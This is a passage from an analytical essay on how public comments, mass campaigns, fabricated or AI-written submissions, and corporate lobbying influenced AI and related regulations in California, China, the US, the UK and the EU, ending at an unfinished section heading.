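It is much harder to say how far the written comments caused the cuts. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who led the campaign for the 2020 privacy measure, cast the only vote against opening the draft and argued that it was far too broad. In February 2025 a group of state legislators told the agency that it was straying into questions about AI that were theirs to decide. Governor Gavin Newsom also wrote to warn the agency of the costs to California's technology industry.

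Newsom's letter can't have caused the board to narrow the rules, because the board told its staff to do so on 4 April and Newsom wrote later that month, welcoming the decision. The board may, however, have guessed what the governor thought. The business comments, the legislators' letter and Mactaggart's objections all came before the April meeting and pushed in the same direction, so the dates don't separate their effects. The argument about legal authority had extra force whoever made it, because a company could have repeated it in court.

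The board may have cut the rules because of political pressure and used the comments to decide what to cut. Even so, a commenter who explains exactly which definition to change has an advantage when a board decides it needs to scale back a rule.

### China's measures on generative AI

Outsiders can compare the draft and final versions of China's rules on generative AI, but they can't read the comments submitted on the draft. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and accepted comments until 10 May. The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, appeared in July and took effect on 15 August.

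| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final measures of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Expressly exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
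| Prohibited output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Providers must act promptly, including by retraining, but with no fixed deadline |
| Users | Must supply their real identities | No such clause |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law set a penalty | No amounts of its own |

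Some of the draft's duties were impossible to fulfil. Language models generate plausible text that is sometimes wrong, so no provider could guarantee that every answer would be true, and no one could check the truth of the enormous amounts of text used in training. The final rules require providers to make an effort to meet these duties rather than guarantee the result. The regulator also added articles that encourage innovation, shared computing resources and access to public data.

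China's regulator made concessions mainly on technical feasibility and on how much of the industry the rules would cover. It did not soften the political requirements in the same way. Services must still uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that undermines state power, and providers are still responsible for what their services produce.

Chinese legal scholars and lawyers had publicly criticised the draft, particularly its demands for accuracy. Chinese technology companies had an obvious interest in the same changes. Baidu had introduced its chatbot in March, and Alibaba unveiled its own model on the day the draft came out. But the regulator published neither the submissions nor an explanation of how it had handled them. Researchers therefore cannot measure how much of what a company asked for it got, or search its letter for text reused in the rules, so claims about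 which company won which change rest on inference.

The evidence for pressure from inside the state is stronger. On 28 April, while the comment period was still open, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy-making body, called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI, for an environment that encouraged innovation, and for the prevention of risks. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet censor, had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final measures. They included the main economic planning agency and the industry and science ministries, which have more reason than the censor to want a successful AI industry. China's economy was also recovering weakly from the pandemic, and its companies were trying to catch up with American ones.

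The Politburo's statement and the new signatories could probably have led to a softer text without public comments, but they explain the direction of the changes better than the details. Removing a three-month deadline for retraining doesn't follow from a general instruction to support innovation. Someone who understood how companies build these models probably had to point out the problem with the deadline, whether in a formal comment, in a meeting or from within one of the ministries.

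Companies also gained less in practice than the table suggests. China's Cybersecurity Law already required users of many online services to register with their real identities, so deleting the real-name clause from the draft did not make chatbots anonymous. The regulator has taken a broad view of which services could shape public opinion, and by the end of 2024 it had registered 302 generative AI services. In February 2024 a national standards committee issued a technical document with tests for providers. Under these tests, providers must not use a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must pass a safety check. Providers can meet these limits, whereas they could not meet the draft's requirement for truth, but they still need the regulator's approval before they offer a chatbot to the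 public.

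## When large numbers of public comments matter

Citizens who comment on a draft rule seldom change its wording. In Logeart's data on EU acts, their success rate was 0.06 per cent when measured by text reuse. Campaign groups still work hard to get people to comment. In *Political Information in Bureaucratic Policymaking*, Judge-Lord used plagiarism-detection methods to trace 48 million comments on American rules. He found that 100 organisations had mobilised more than 80 per cent of them, and that 87 of those lobbied in coalitions with one another.

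A large number of comments can matter to officials for three reasons. The first is that the comments may contain facts or arguments the officials didn't have. Extra copies of the same letter add no new information, but ten thousand people each describing what an automated system did to them might add a good deal.

A mass comment campaign may also show how many people hold a view and how much they care. The number of comments is a poor guide to this, since it depends partly on the size of the organiser's mailing list. Finally, the comments may amount to a political threat if the people who sent them look likely to complain to legislators or newspapers, or to vote differently. These people don't have to be representative of the public, since a minister can reasonably fear a small minority that is angry and well organised.

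The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (2021) argues that 50,000 identical submissions are, in most cases, no different from one. This is right about the information they contain but less convincing about the political threat they pose, since 50,000 people can cause a politician more trouble than one can.

### Form letters at the Environmental Protection Agency

Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the flood?*, studied 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 2012 and 2017. They defined a campaign as any set of identical or nearly identical comments that an organisation sponsored and its supporters sent. The EPA mentioned campaigns in its published responses, but cited them at lower rates than other comments. Its final rules generally didn't match the changes commenters had requested, especially those requested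 in campaigns.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019), a summary by a member of the team, gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered 21 rules. The team compared the changes requested in 720 campaigns and 417 comments from companies and other organisations with what the EPA did on five points: whom the rule covered, which substances it covered, what outcomes it required, when it took effect, and how firms had to monitor and report. The EPA's changes matched the requests 26 per cent of the time for campaigns and 42 per cent for the organisations' own comments. The EPA acknowledged both kinds about equally often (81 and 79 per cent), but it referred to the average campaign 3 times and the average comment from an organisation 14 times.

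The average campaign letter had 223 words, enough to ask for a stricter rule but hardly enough to propose a way of monitoring emissions and show that it works. An official who agreed with the letter would still have to write the clause and find evidence to defend it in court. Balla and colleagues similarly conclude that the EPA's legal duties outweighed political considerations because campaign letters contained little of the "relevant matter" that agencies must consider.

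Part of the gap may come from what each side wanted. Campaigns by supporters of regulation mostly demanded stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter duties or later deadlines. Late in the process, an agency can probably move a deadline more easily than it can tighten a whole rule.

Most of these campaigns were also fairly small. The median was 408 submissions, too few to put much pressure on a federal agency, while a few enormous campaigns raised the mean to 10,487. The results are therefore better evidence about ordinary campaigns than about the enormous ones.

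In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord, who favours studying whole lobbying coalitions, raises the more basic objection that Balla and colleagues are in effect comparing letters from the Sierra Club's digital team with letters from its lawyers. A better test is whether the lawyers are more successful when a campaign supports them.

For a sample of American rules, Judge-Lord scored each lobbying coalition from −2 (it got the opposite of what it wanted) to +2 (it got mostly what it wanted). On a 2015 rule about which waters the Clean Water Act protects, 15 environmental organisations mobilised almost 944,000 comments in support of a 69-page technical submission, and scored +1. On a rule about fine particles in the air, a coalition of three groups that ran no campaign also scored +1.

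Across the sample, Judge-Lord found little evidence that campaigns directly increased success. They may have helped indirectly, because members of Congress were more likely to get involved when groups had mobilised the public, and coalitions with more members of Congress on their side did better. But legislators disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions, whereas public interest coalitions ran most of the campaigns. Judge-Lord also warns that groups may decide whether to campaign based on their chances of winning. If they campaign mainly when those chances are poor, a real effect might not show up in the data.

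### The UK consultation on copyright and AI

The British government consulted from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 on whether AI developers should need permission to train models on copyright works. It set out four options and said it preferred option 3, which would let developers copy any work they had lawful access to unless the rights holder had opted out, much as in EU law.

The UK government received 11,520 consultation responses, 10,110 through an online survey and 1,410 by email, according to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The percentages in an earlier progress statement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covered only the online survey. Those in the final report also included the preferences that officials could identify in the emails.

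| Option | Online survey only | With emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1. Require a licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Let developers copy, with no opt-out | 0.5% | Very few |
| 3. Let developers copy unless the rights holder opts out (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |

Over 3,000 responses, just under a third of the total, followed templates that organisations had circulated. Even if all of them backed option 1, its support among the remaining responses would still be above 70 per cent.

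As DSIT acknowledges, the figures partly reflect the large response from individual creators and the creative industries. They therefore do not show what the British public thought. Most respondents from the technology sector preferred option 3 or option 2, but there were far fewer of them.

In March 2026 the government announced that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It decided to leave the law unchanged for now, rather than adopt option 1, while it gathered more evidence and worked with industry on best practice for disclosing training data. This is close to what the 10 per cent who chose option 0 had asked for.

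The creative industries did much better than they would have under the government's proposal, but they had gained little beyond promises compared with existing law. Many supporters of option 1, however, were content with copyright law itself and mainly wanted ways to enforce it, such as requiring developers to reveal what they had trained on.

The creative industries were certainly well organised. *UK Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes a high-profile campaign by well-known names against any use of copyright works for training without explicit consent. The firm's earlier commentary, *A Year on from UK Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treated the lopsided responses as a sign of that campaign's success. The publicity probably explains much of the volume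 of responses, but it is harder to say how much of the government's retreat it explains.

Parliament also applied pressure when the House of Lords tried to add copyright provisions to a data bill. Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* recounts that the bill went back and forth between the two houses until they settled on a duty to report. The resulting act gave the government until 18 March 2026 to publish an assessment of all four options, including their economic effects on individual creators and small firms. Ministers could no longer drop the subject quietly or push option 3 through without answering its critics in public. They had also just seen how much trouble the Lords could cause over any further bill.

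Option 3 had few supporters, even among those it was meant to help. Several developers of large models predicted that so many rights holders would opt out that the exception would have little practical effect, and they wanted option 2. Creators' groups predicted instead that opting out would be so burdensome that few individuals would manage it. The government said it couldn't tell which would happen. It also doubted that the change would bring much AI training to Britain, since developers can and mostly do train their models in other countries.

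The government gave the "strong views from the consultation" as one reason for its decision, alongside gaps in the evidence and developments abroad. No document shows what it would have done with 500 responses instead of 11,520. I would not attribute the decision entirely to the number of responses, because the arguments against option 3 would have been just as good in 500 responses, and the Lords might have rebelled anyway. The volume probably made it harder to dismiss the opposition as a few large publishers and record companies.

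Several features of the British consultation help explain the contrast with the EPA. Respondents chose between four broad policies, so a short letter could state a complete position. Ministers, who depend on Parliament, made the decision, and they could satisfy much of the opposition by doing nothing, which required no drafting.

### Fabricated and machine-written comments

The number of comments is evidence of public opinion only if real people meant to send them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster speeds. It received more than 22 million comments. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that New York's attorney general concluded that 18 million of them were fake.

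An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. Another 7.7 million apparently came from one 19-year-old student, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* The commission had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived and went ahead with it, so the fake comments may have changed nothing.

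The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, which summarises a report by Balla and others, treats form letters, the use of AI and fabrication as separate problems. Form letters come from real people who choose to sign them. A sincere complaint that a chatbot has put into better English is also a genuine comment, but a letter is fake if the writer signs a neighbour's name, even if they typed it by hand.

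A 2025 case from southern California shows how hard it can be to tell which of these has happened. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people, had spent nearly two years on rules to discourage gas-fired furnaces and water heaters. The district usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 opposing these rules. In June, its board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

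Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that sells what it calls an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

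Some of the messages looked odd. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the officer's own staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about it. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were fake, but the three denials mean that some people's names were probably used without their consent.

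No one has proven that AI wrote the letters. CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura that the company had not used its AI tools in this campaign, which a Sierra Club adviser found hard to believe, and Planning Magazine reports that the agency reached no definite conclusion. The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, a consultant with an interest in claiming success, said in a sponsored article that the platform had made "the ultimate difference". But almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have decided the outcome.

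Similar accusations have since come up in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people denied sending comments that opposed air-quality rules. The comments were part of a campaign run by another firm that advertises its use of AI. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the accused group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying the rules.

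Agencies and researchers find campaigns by looking for near-identical letters, often with MinHash, a technique that quickly estimates how much text two documents share. Language models make this safeguard less useful. Spangher and colleagues warn that campaigns increasingly evade MinHash by paraphrasing, shuffling sentences or having a language model rewrite each letter. Filters based on length may also fail. The two-page minimum that Tran and colleagues set removed 2,024 form comments averaging 184 words, but a language model can easily expand a comment of that length to three pages.

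Fabricated letters do the most damage when officials count comments to gauge public opinion. They matter less when officials are looking for information, because a factual claim can be checked regardless of who sent it. They also work as a political threat as long as nobody checks whether they are real. The South Coast agency is now considering a secure comment portal and a step requiring senders to prove they are human.

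### Letting a language model read the submissions

After its copyright consultation, the British government promised that a human would read every response without the help of AI. The reading took about eighty officials. Few public bodies can assign that many people to such a task, and researchers have even fewer people available.

Bertaglia and colleagues built an alternative and tried it on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law on matters such as addictive design and misleading influencer marketing. The Commission's call for evidence drew 4,325 submissions between July and October 2025. Markeviciute, in *What do Europeans have to say about the Digital Fairness Act?*, calls this a record and attributes it largely to hundreds of gamers. About 94 per cent were short texts typed into a web form, and the rest included longer documents.

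The program handled 4,322 of them as follows:

1. Software converted the attached PDFs to text and removed page numbers, repeated headers and garbled pages.
2. It split each document into paragraphs and scored them, so that the model would not waste time on fragments. Short web-form texts skipped this step.
3. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, read each passage separately. It could assign one of seven topics that the researchers had defined in advance, or invent a label if none of them fitted.
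4. For every topic, the model had to copy out at least one supporting quotation word for word.
5. The researchers merged 1,458 invented labels into 224, partly by hand.

The analysis produced 15,368 topic annotations with 20,951 quotations. Readers can check an annotation by clicking through to the original paragraph. When the researchers compared the quotations with their sources, 99.1 per cent matched and about 190 did not. The invented labels also revealed concerns that the seven topics would have missed, such as age verification and payment companies' power to block purchases.

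A matching quotation proves that someone wrote those words, but not that the model assigned them the right topic. Bertaglia and colleagues leave a systematic check of the topics to future work. The annotations also don't record whether the writer was for or against anything, so a charity that wants to ban addictive design and a company that wants to keep it legal are both recorded as mentioning the same topic.

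Other losses happen before the model reads a word. The paragraph score is:

score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × share of letters − 0.35 × digits

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and the model normally skips paragraphs that score below 0.50. Someone might propose changing a rule for the most capable AI models by writing "Article 4(2): 5 days → 15 days". That line would probably score below the threshold because it is short and full of digits, even though it may be the most important one in the submission. A fallback that admits each document's best-scoring paragraphs reduces this risk, mainly for short papers. Bertaglia and colleagues found that the score works badly on tables, lists of recommendations and short formulaic statements. They also warn that if the software reads across the columns of a page instead of down them, no later step can repair the text.

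Because the model processes one paragraph at a time, it can also miss an argument that spans several. A trade association may welcome a proposal's aims in one paragraph and reject all its main provisions in the next.

In *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026), the campaign group Open Future tried to identify positions as well as topics. It had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify all 432 responses to an EU call for evidence on copyright, which closed in June 2026. It counted 241 responses from rights holders, 33 from the AI and technology industry and only 23 from individual citizens, a very different mix from the British consultation on much the same subject. The group calls its coding "by definition lossy" and advises readers to treat the counts as orders of magnitude. It had also submitted its own proposal, and it concluded that only the small set of responses that included this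 proposal addressed both of the Commission's aims. That may be true, but because the group was assessing its own proposal, readers have good reason to want the quotations behind the classifications.

Software of this kind could help officials separate information from opinion. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that American agencies use AI to group comments by the issues they raise. Agencies would count form letters as a sign of public concern but would not treat each copy as independent technical evidence. But an agency must still answer the important points, including one that appears in a single letter and that the software has overlooked. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials warn that courts may overturn agency actions that involved AI.

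## What the EU AI Act took from its own consultations

In February 2020, before any legal text for the EU AI Act existed, the European Commission published a White Paper on AI that set out policy options. The Commission took comments until 14 June and received 1,216 contributions, about a tenth as many as the British consultation on copyright.

The White Paper already proposed binding requirements for "high-risk" AI, with a two-part test for what counted. The system had to operate in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as health care, and the particular use had to be risky too, so software that schedules hospital appointments would not normally qualify.

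Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022), in *Of Hypothesis and Facts*, count 60 questions in the consultation, 42 of them with fixed answers. The questions covered support for European AI research and industry, the risks of AI, whether to confine new rules to high-risk systems, and whether to update the law on product safety and liability. About 450 respondents also attached a written paper.

### What respondents wanted

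*AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) used the fixed answers to compare different kinds of organisation. It left out 460 contributions that did not identify the sender, another 132 from private citizens and another 119 from outside the EU. Of the remaining 505, businesses and their associations sent 201, NGOs 109, academic institutions 85, and others, such as trade unions and public authorities, 110. Only 52 of the 201 businesses worked mainly in technology.

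Respondents rated six concerns about AI from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important), then rated six possible legal requirements on the same scale. In their preprint *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith averaged each set of answers and estimated a typical score for each kind of organisation. They also reported the results for each concern separately.

| | Business | Academic | NGOs | Others |
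|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI may breach fundamental rights | 4.30 | 4.63 | 4.81 | 4.70 |
| It may discriminate | 4.24 | 4.57 | 4.75 | 4.68 |
| It may endanger safety | 4.02 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 4.61 |
| Nobody may be able to explain its actions | 3.84 | 4.44 | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| It is not always accurate | 3.57 | 4.15 | 4.29 | 4.46 |
| Victims may find it harder to get compensation | 3.55 | 4.11 | 4.52 | 4.42 |
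| **All six concerns** | 3.92 | 4.39 | 4.60 | 4.57 |
| **Importance of the six legal requirements** | 4.18 | 4.54 | 4.72 | 4.76 |

All four groups ranked fundamental rights as their top concern and discrimination second. Business was less worried than the other groups about every issue, and its gap with NGOs was widest on compensation, which companies might have to pay.

The six requirements were good training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and clear liability and safety rules. Even businesses rated them, on average, above "important". Businesses and NGOs differed most on human oversight and least on robustness and accuracy, which a company's customers also want.

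These scores probably overstate the agreement, because respondents were asked whether a requirement mattered, not how strict it should be. A company and a charity could both give human oversight a 5 while imagining very different amounts of it. The written comments that Tallberg and colleagues quote show more conflict. The Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation", while PICUM, an NGO that works on behalf of undocumented migrants, wanted a trusted outsider, not the companies themselves, to check compliance.

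Business and the other groups also differed more in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, although in the preprint's results this pattern is statistically significant only for concerns, not for the requirements. It is unclear whether technology firms worried less than other firms, because the article reports that they did but the preprint's table shows the opposite. The two kinds of firm did not differ significantly on the requirements.

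### What reached the Commission's proposal

Five of the six requirements became duties for high-risk systems in the April 2021 proposal and stayed in the law adopted in 2024. The Commission moved the sixth, liability, to a separate directive that it later withdrew.

Almost everyone who answered the questionnaire therefore got most of what they had called important. This is very little evidence that their answers influenced the Act, because the Commission had already decided on all six requirements and listed them in the White Paper before anyone answered.

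Grozdanovski and De Cooman also suspect that the Commission used the consultation to validate a policy it had already chosen, but they base this on differences between the proposal and the responses. They say the responses did not support a single law covering all sectors, the White Paper's definition of high risk, or the proposal's four levels of risk, which range from banned uses to uses with no binding duties.

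Their point that only 21.63 per cent of respondents agreed with the definition is weaker than it looks, because 63.08 per cent gave no answer and just 4.52 per cent disagreed. Supporters outnumbered opponents by almost five to one. The Commission's proposal also replaced the two-part test with lists, which covered AI used as a safety component in products that already need outside checks, and eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement.

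The claim that most respondents wanted separate rules for each sector rests on free-text answers. Grozdanovski and De Cooman give no count for these answers and did not have the attached papers. Respondents may well have preferred sectoral rules, but it is hard to say by how much.

Of the respondents, 37.66 per cent supported the decision to concentrate on high-risk systems and 27.22 per cent opposed it. A second, smaller consultation on the Commission's early policy options drew 131 responses. According to Grozdanovski and De Cooman, about 45 per cent of these respondents wanted binding requirements for high-risk systems only, and fewer than 5 per cent saw no need for a new law. They accept that the Commission followed its respondents here.

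The proposal addressed many of the uses that worried respondents. They named recruitment software, critical infrastructure and policing, all of which went on the high-risk list. They also named behavioural manipulation, and the proposal banned some forms of it. Respondents raised autonomous weapons too, but the Act excludes military uses. Some of this overlap predates the consultation, because the White Paper had already singled out recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places.

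### The filtering account

In *What Survives Legalisation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) proposes that legal drafting shaped what the Act kept by filtering out broad claims, whether they came from a multinational or a charity. A law has to state who must do what and which authority will check. A demand that developers keep logs can become an article that a company is fined for breaking, unlike a statement that Europe should lead the world in AI or that AI must respect human dignity.

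To test this, Lake took 326 of the position papers from the White Paper consultation. A program searched their sentences for trigger words linked to different themes. "Prosperity", for example, counted towards innovation and "human rights" towards fundamental rights. A clustering algorithm then sorted the papers into six groups by their mix of themes, and Lake compared each group's mix with those of the White Paper and the adopted Act.

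From the first document to the second, resemblance fell least for the group that wrote mostly about standards, certification and oversight, and more for the group concerned with rights. It fell most for the innovation and industry groups, although companies and business associations made up roughly 70 per cent of the industry group. Lake concludes that the outcome depended on whether a claim could take legal form, and that resources did not protect claims that couldn't.

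The idea is plausible, but the conclusion is much stronger than the test supports. The trigger words for the governance theme include "regulation", and the phrase "this Regulation" is used throughout the Act to mean the Act itself. Governance grew more than any other theme between the White Paper and the Act, and at least part of that growth could come from this phrase.

The program also records subjects but not positions, so it counts both "regulation should be minimal" and "regulation should be strict" as governance. Like text reuse, it doesn't capture the influence of a company that persuades officials to leave out a duty. Such a company may even seem to have lost, because the Act contains so little on the subject the company raised.

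The thesis is also inconsistent about how many sentences the program classified. Lake reports about 9 per cent, but the appendix implies about half. Lake also says the pattern is already visible in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but analysed only the White Paper and the final Act. Lake cites Tallberg and colleagues as showing that shared beliefs matter more than resources for influence, but they measured preferences, not influence.

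### Lobbying on general-purpose AI

The rules that matter most for the largest AI developers were not in the White Paper or the 2021 proposal, so the 2020 submissions can't explain them. They entered the text during negotiations in the Council and Parliament, where companies lobbied hard.

The best record of this is *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), written by Camille Schyns for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying and obtained many of the documents through freedom of information requests. It covers the period up to early 2023. The Commission at first thought it unnecessary even to define general-purpose AI, because the Act regulated only high-risk uses. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed requirements for companies that provide general-purpose AI.

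Google told the Commission that some of the Act's requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose AI systems. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, the next to chair the Council, that the Act needed no specific section on them. BSA, a software industry association, urged the EU to reject the proposals, and the United States government sent a paper with similar objections. The common argument was that duties should fall on whoever uses a model for a high-risk purpose, not on the company that built it. In December 2022 the Council postponed the detailed rules by at least a year and a half so that the Commission could first study and consult on them.

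OpenAI made much the same case. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published a paper that the company had sent to officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI asked them to drop an amendment that would have made an AI system high-risk if its output could pass for a human's. The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. That text was Parliament's position for the negotiations with the Council, although Perrigo calls it the final text of the law.

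ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had changed the debate by then. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) say in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that its popularity surprised EU legislators. In March 2023, the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June, Parliament had replaced this proposal with a separate set of duties for "foundation models", the large models on which developers build other products.

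Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that Members of Parliament recorded 277 meetings on AI in 2023, up to mid-October, two-thirds of them with companies or trade associations. At the top of the Commission, 84 of 97 meetings were with these groups. Many Members of Parliament did not have to report their meetings, so the true number for Parliament was probably higher.

Readers can compare the companies' papers with the law, which makes the papers more informative than the meeting counts. Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law in 2024.

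| Request | Who made it | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No separate section on general-purpose AI | Microsoft, 2022 | Not met: the Act has a chapter on it |
| General-purpose AI not high-risk by default | OpenAI and Google, 2022 | Met |
| No references to independent experts in the duties on developers | Microsoft, 2023 | Largely met: developers may do the required evaluations themselves |
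| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 | Mostly not met: developers must publish a summary of their training data |
| Transparency duties only for images, audio and video | Microsoft, 2023 | Not met: they also cover chatbots and generated text |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft, October 2023 | Partly met: only the heaviest duties are limited to them |
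| No special tier for advanced models | Google, October 2023 | Not met |

The record is mixed, and the rows are not equally important. Freedom from compulsory outside evaluation may matter more to a developer than several of the requests it failed to win.

The Act left developers of general-purpose models worse off than the 2021 proposal would have, since the proposal contained no duties for those models, but it left most of them better off than Parliament's position of June 2023 would have. Parliament wanted every provider of a foundation model to identify and reduce the model's risks, whereas the Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says that technology companies succeeded in watering down key duties.

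Smaller developers gained more from that change than the largest American companies, which were likely to be in the top tier. The smaller developers included Mistral, a French start-up founded in May 2023, and Germany's Aleph Alpha. In the last weeks of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over it.

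Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, a statement the campaign group issued during the final talks, attributes the three governments' stance to lobbying by the American companies. Domestic industry seems at least as likely a cause. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies opposed the rules. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Germany's economy minister called for "innovation-friendly regulation" after French, German and Italian officials had met the industry in October. France had itself proposed rules on general-purpose AI in 2022, before Mistral existed, but it was chairing the Council at the time. The chair is supposed to look for compromise, so the proposal may not have reflected France's own view.

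### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Filtering and lobbying could each explain why general-purpose AI was left out of the high-risk category. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Microsoft made this argument in its lobbying letter, but the drafting problem was real, and officials might have noticed it on their own.

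The absence of a duty to have models evaluated by independent experts is harder to explain by filtering. EU law already requires independent audits of the largest online platforms and outside checks on many products, so this duty could have been written into law too. Lobbying is a better explanation, although few outside bodies could have tested the most advanced models in 2023, and officials may have decided that the duty was unworkable.

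By contrast, the requirement to publish a summary of training data survived even though three of the largest companies opposed it. Filtering easily explains this, because publishing a summary is a clear duty. If lobbying decided the outcome, someone else must have successfully pushed back against the companies, and authors and publishers had strong reasons to do so.

One episode from the negotiations is evidence against filtering as the sole explanation. The Commission suggested letting companies judge whether their systems on the high-risk list posed a significant risk. Parliament's legal service objected that this gave producers too much discretion and seemed to contradict the Act's aim. The negotiators kept an adjusted version, which is in the law. If legal drafting had been the main constraint, the lawyers' objection should have carried more weight. OpenAI and many other companies had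 asked for exemptions of this kind.

A proper test would start with a list of specific requests from all sides, including requests to leave something out. Legal drafters who did not know which requests had succeeded would rate whether each one could become an enforceable provision, and researchers would record who supported and opposed it. If filtering for enforceability is the main mechanism, enforceable requests should succeed at similar rates whoever makes them. If lobbying is the main mechanism, equally enforceable requests should succeed less often when powerful companies opposed them.

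Knowing when the changes were made would also help. Lake's comparison covers only the White Paper and the final Act. If broad claims were already missing from the April 2021 proposal, which the Commission's lawyers had finished but the other institutions had not yet amended, that would support filtering as the explanation. Later losses would more likely reflect bargaining, where there is more room for lobbying.

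The most direct evidence would be the successive drafts from the Council and the three-way negotiations, together with the legal advice and company papers available to officials. If the reference to independent experts disappeared after a lawyer's note about workability, filtering would be the better explanation, but lobbying would be if it disappeared after Microsoft's paper and no official had raised a legal or practical objection. Meta's requests would be especially easy to trace because it gave governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions, set out in columns like the negotiators' working text.

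That document also shows why the two accounts overlap. If only claims in precise legal language survive, organisations that can pay people to write it have an advantage. Filtering could then benefit large companies even without favouritism from officials.

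## How feedback changed the EU code for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act leaves most of the details of its duties for general-purpose models to a code of practice, so developers and their critics repeated many of their earlier arguments while the code was being drafted. This debate is better documented than the earlier one because the three drafts are public and the drafters attached notes to the second and third explaining what commenters had asked for.

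### How the drafting worked

The Commission's AI Office, the unit responsible for general-purpose models, appointed thirteen outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group wrote the rules on transparency and copyright, most of which apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The other three wrote the rules on risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, which apply only to models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired one group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired another. About 1,000 participants could comment on the groups' work.

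An opening consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. The chairs published a first draft on 14 November and received 354 submissions in the two weeks allowed for comment. The second draft came out on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January, and drew 336 submissions, as Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) report in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, about three weeks late, with comments due by 30 March. The chairs did not open another draft to public comment before the Commission released the final text on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

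Participants mostly commented through online forms. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and gave them 2,000 characters, or about 300 words, for comments on the draft as a whole.

### Who could talk to the chairs

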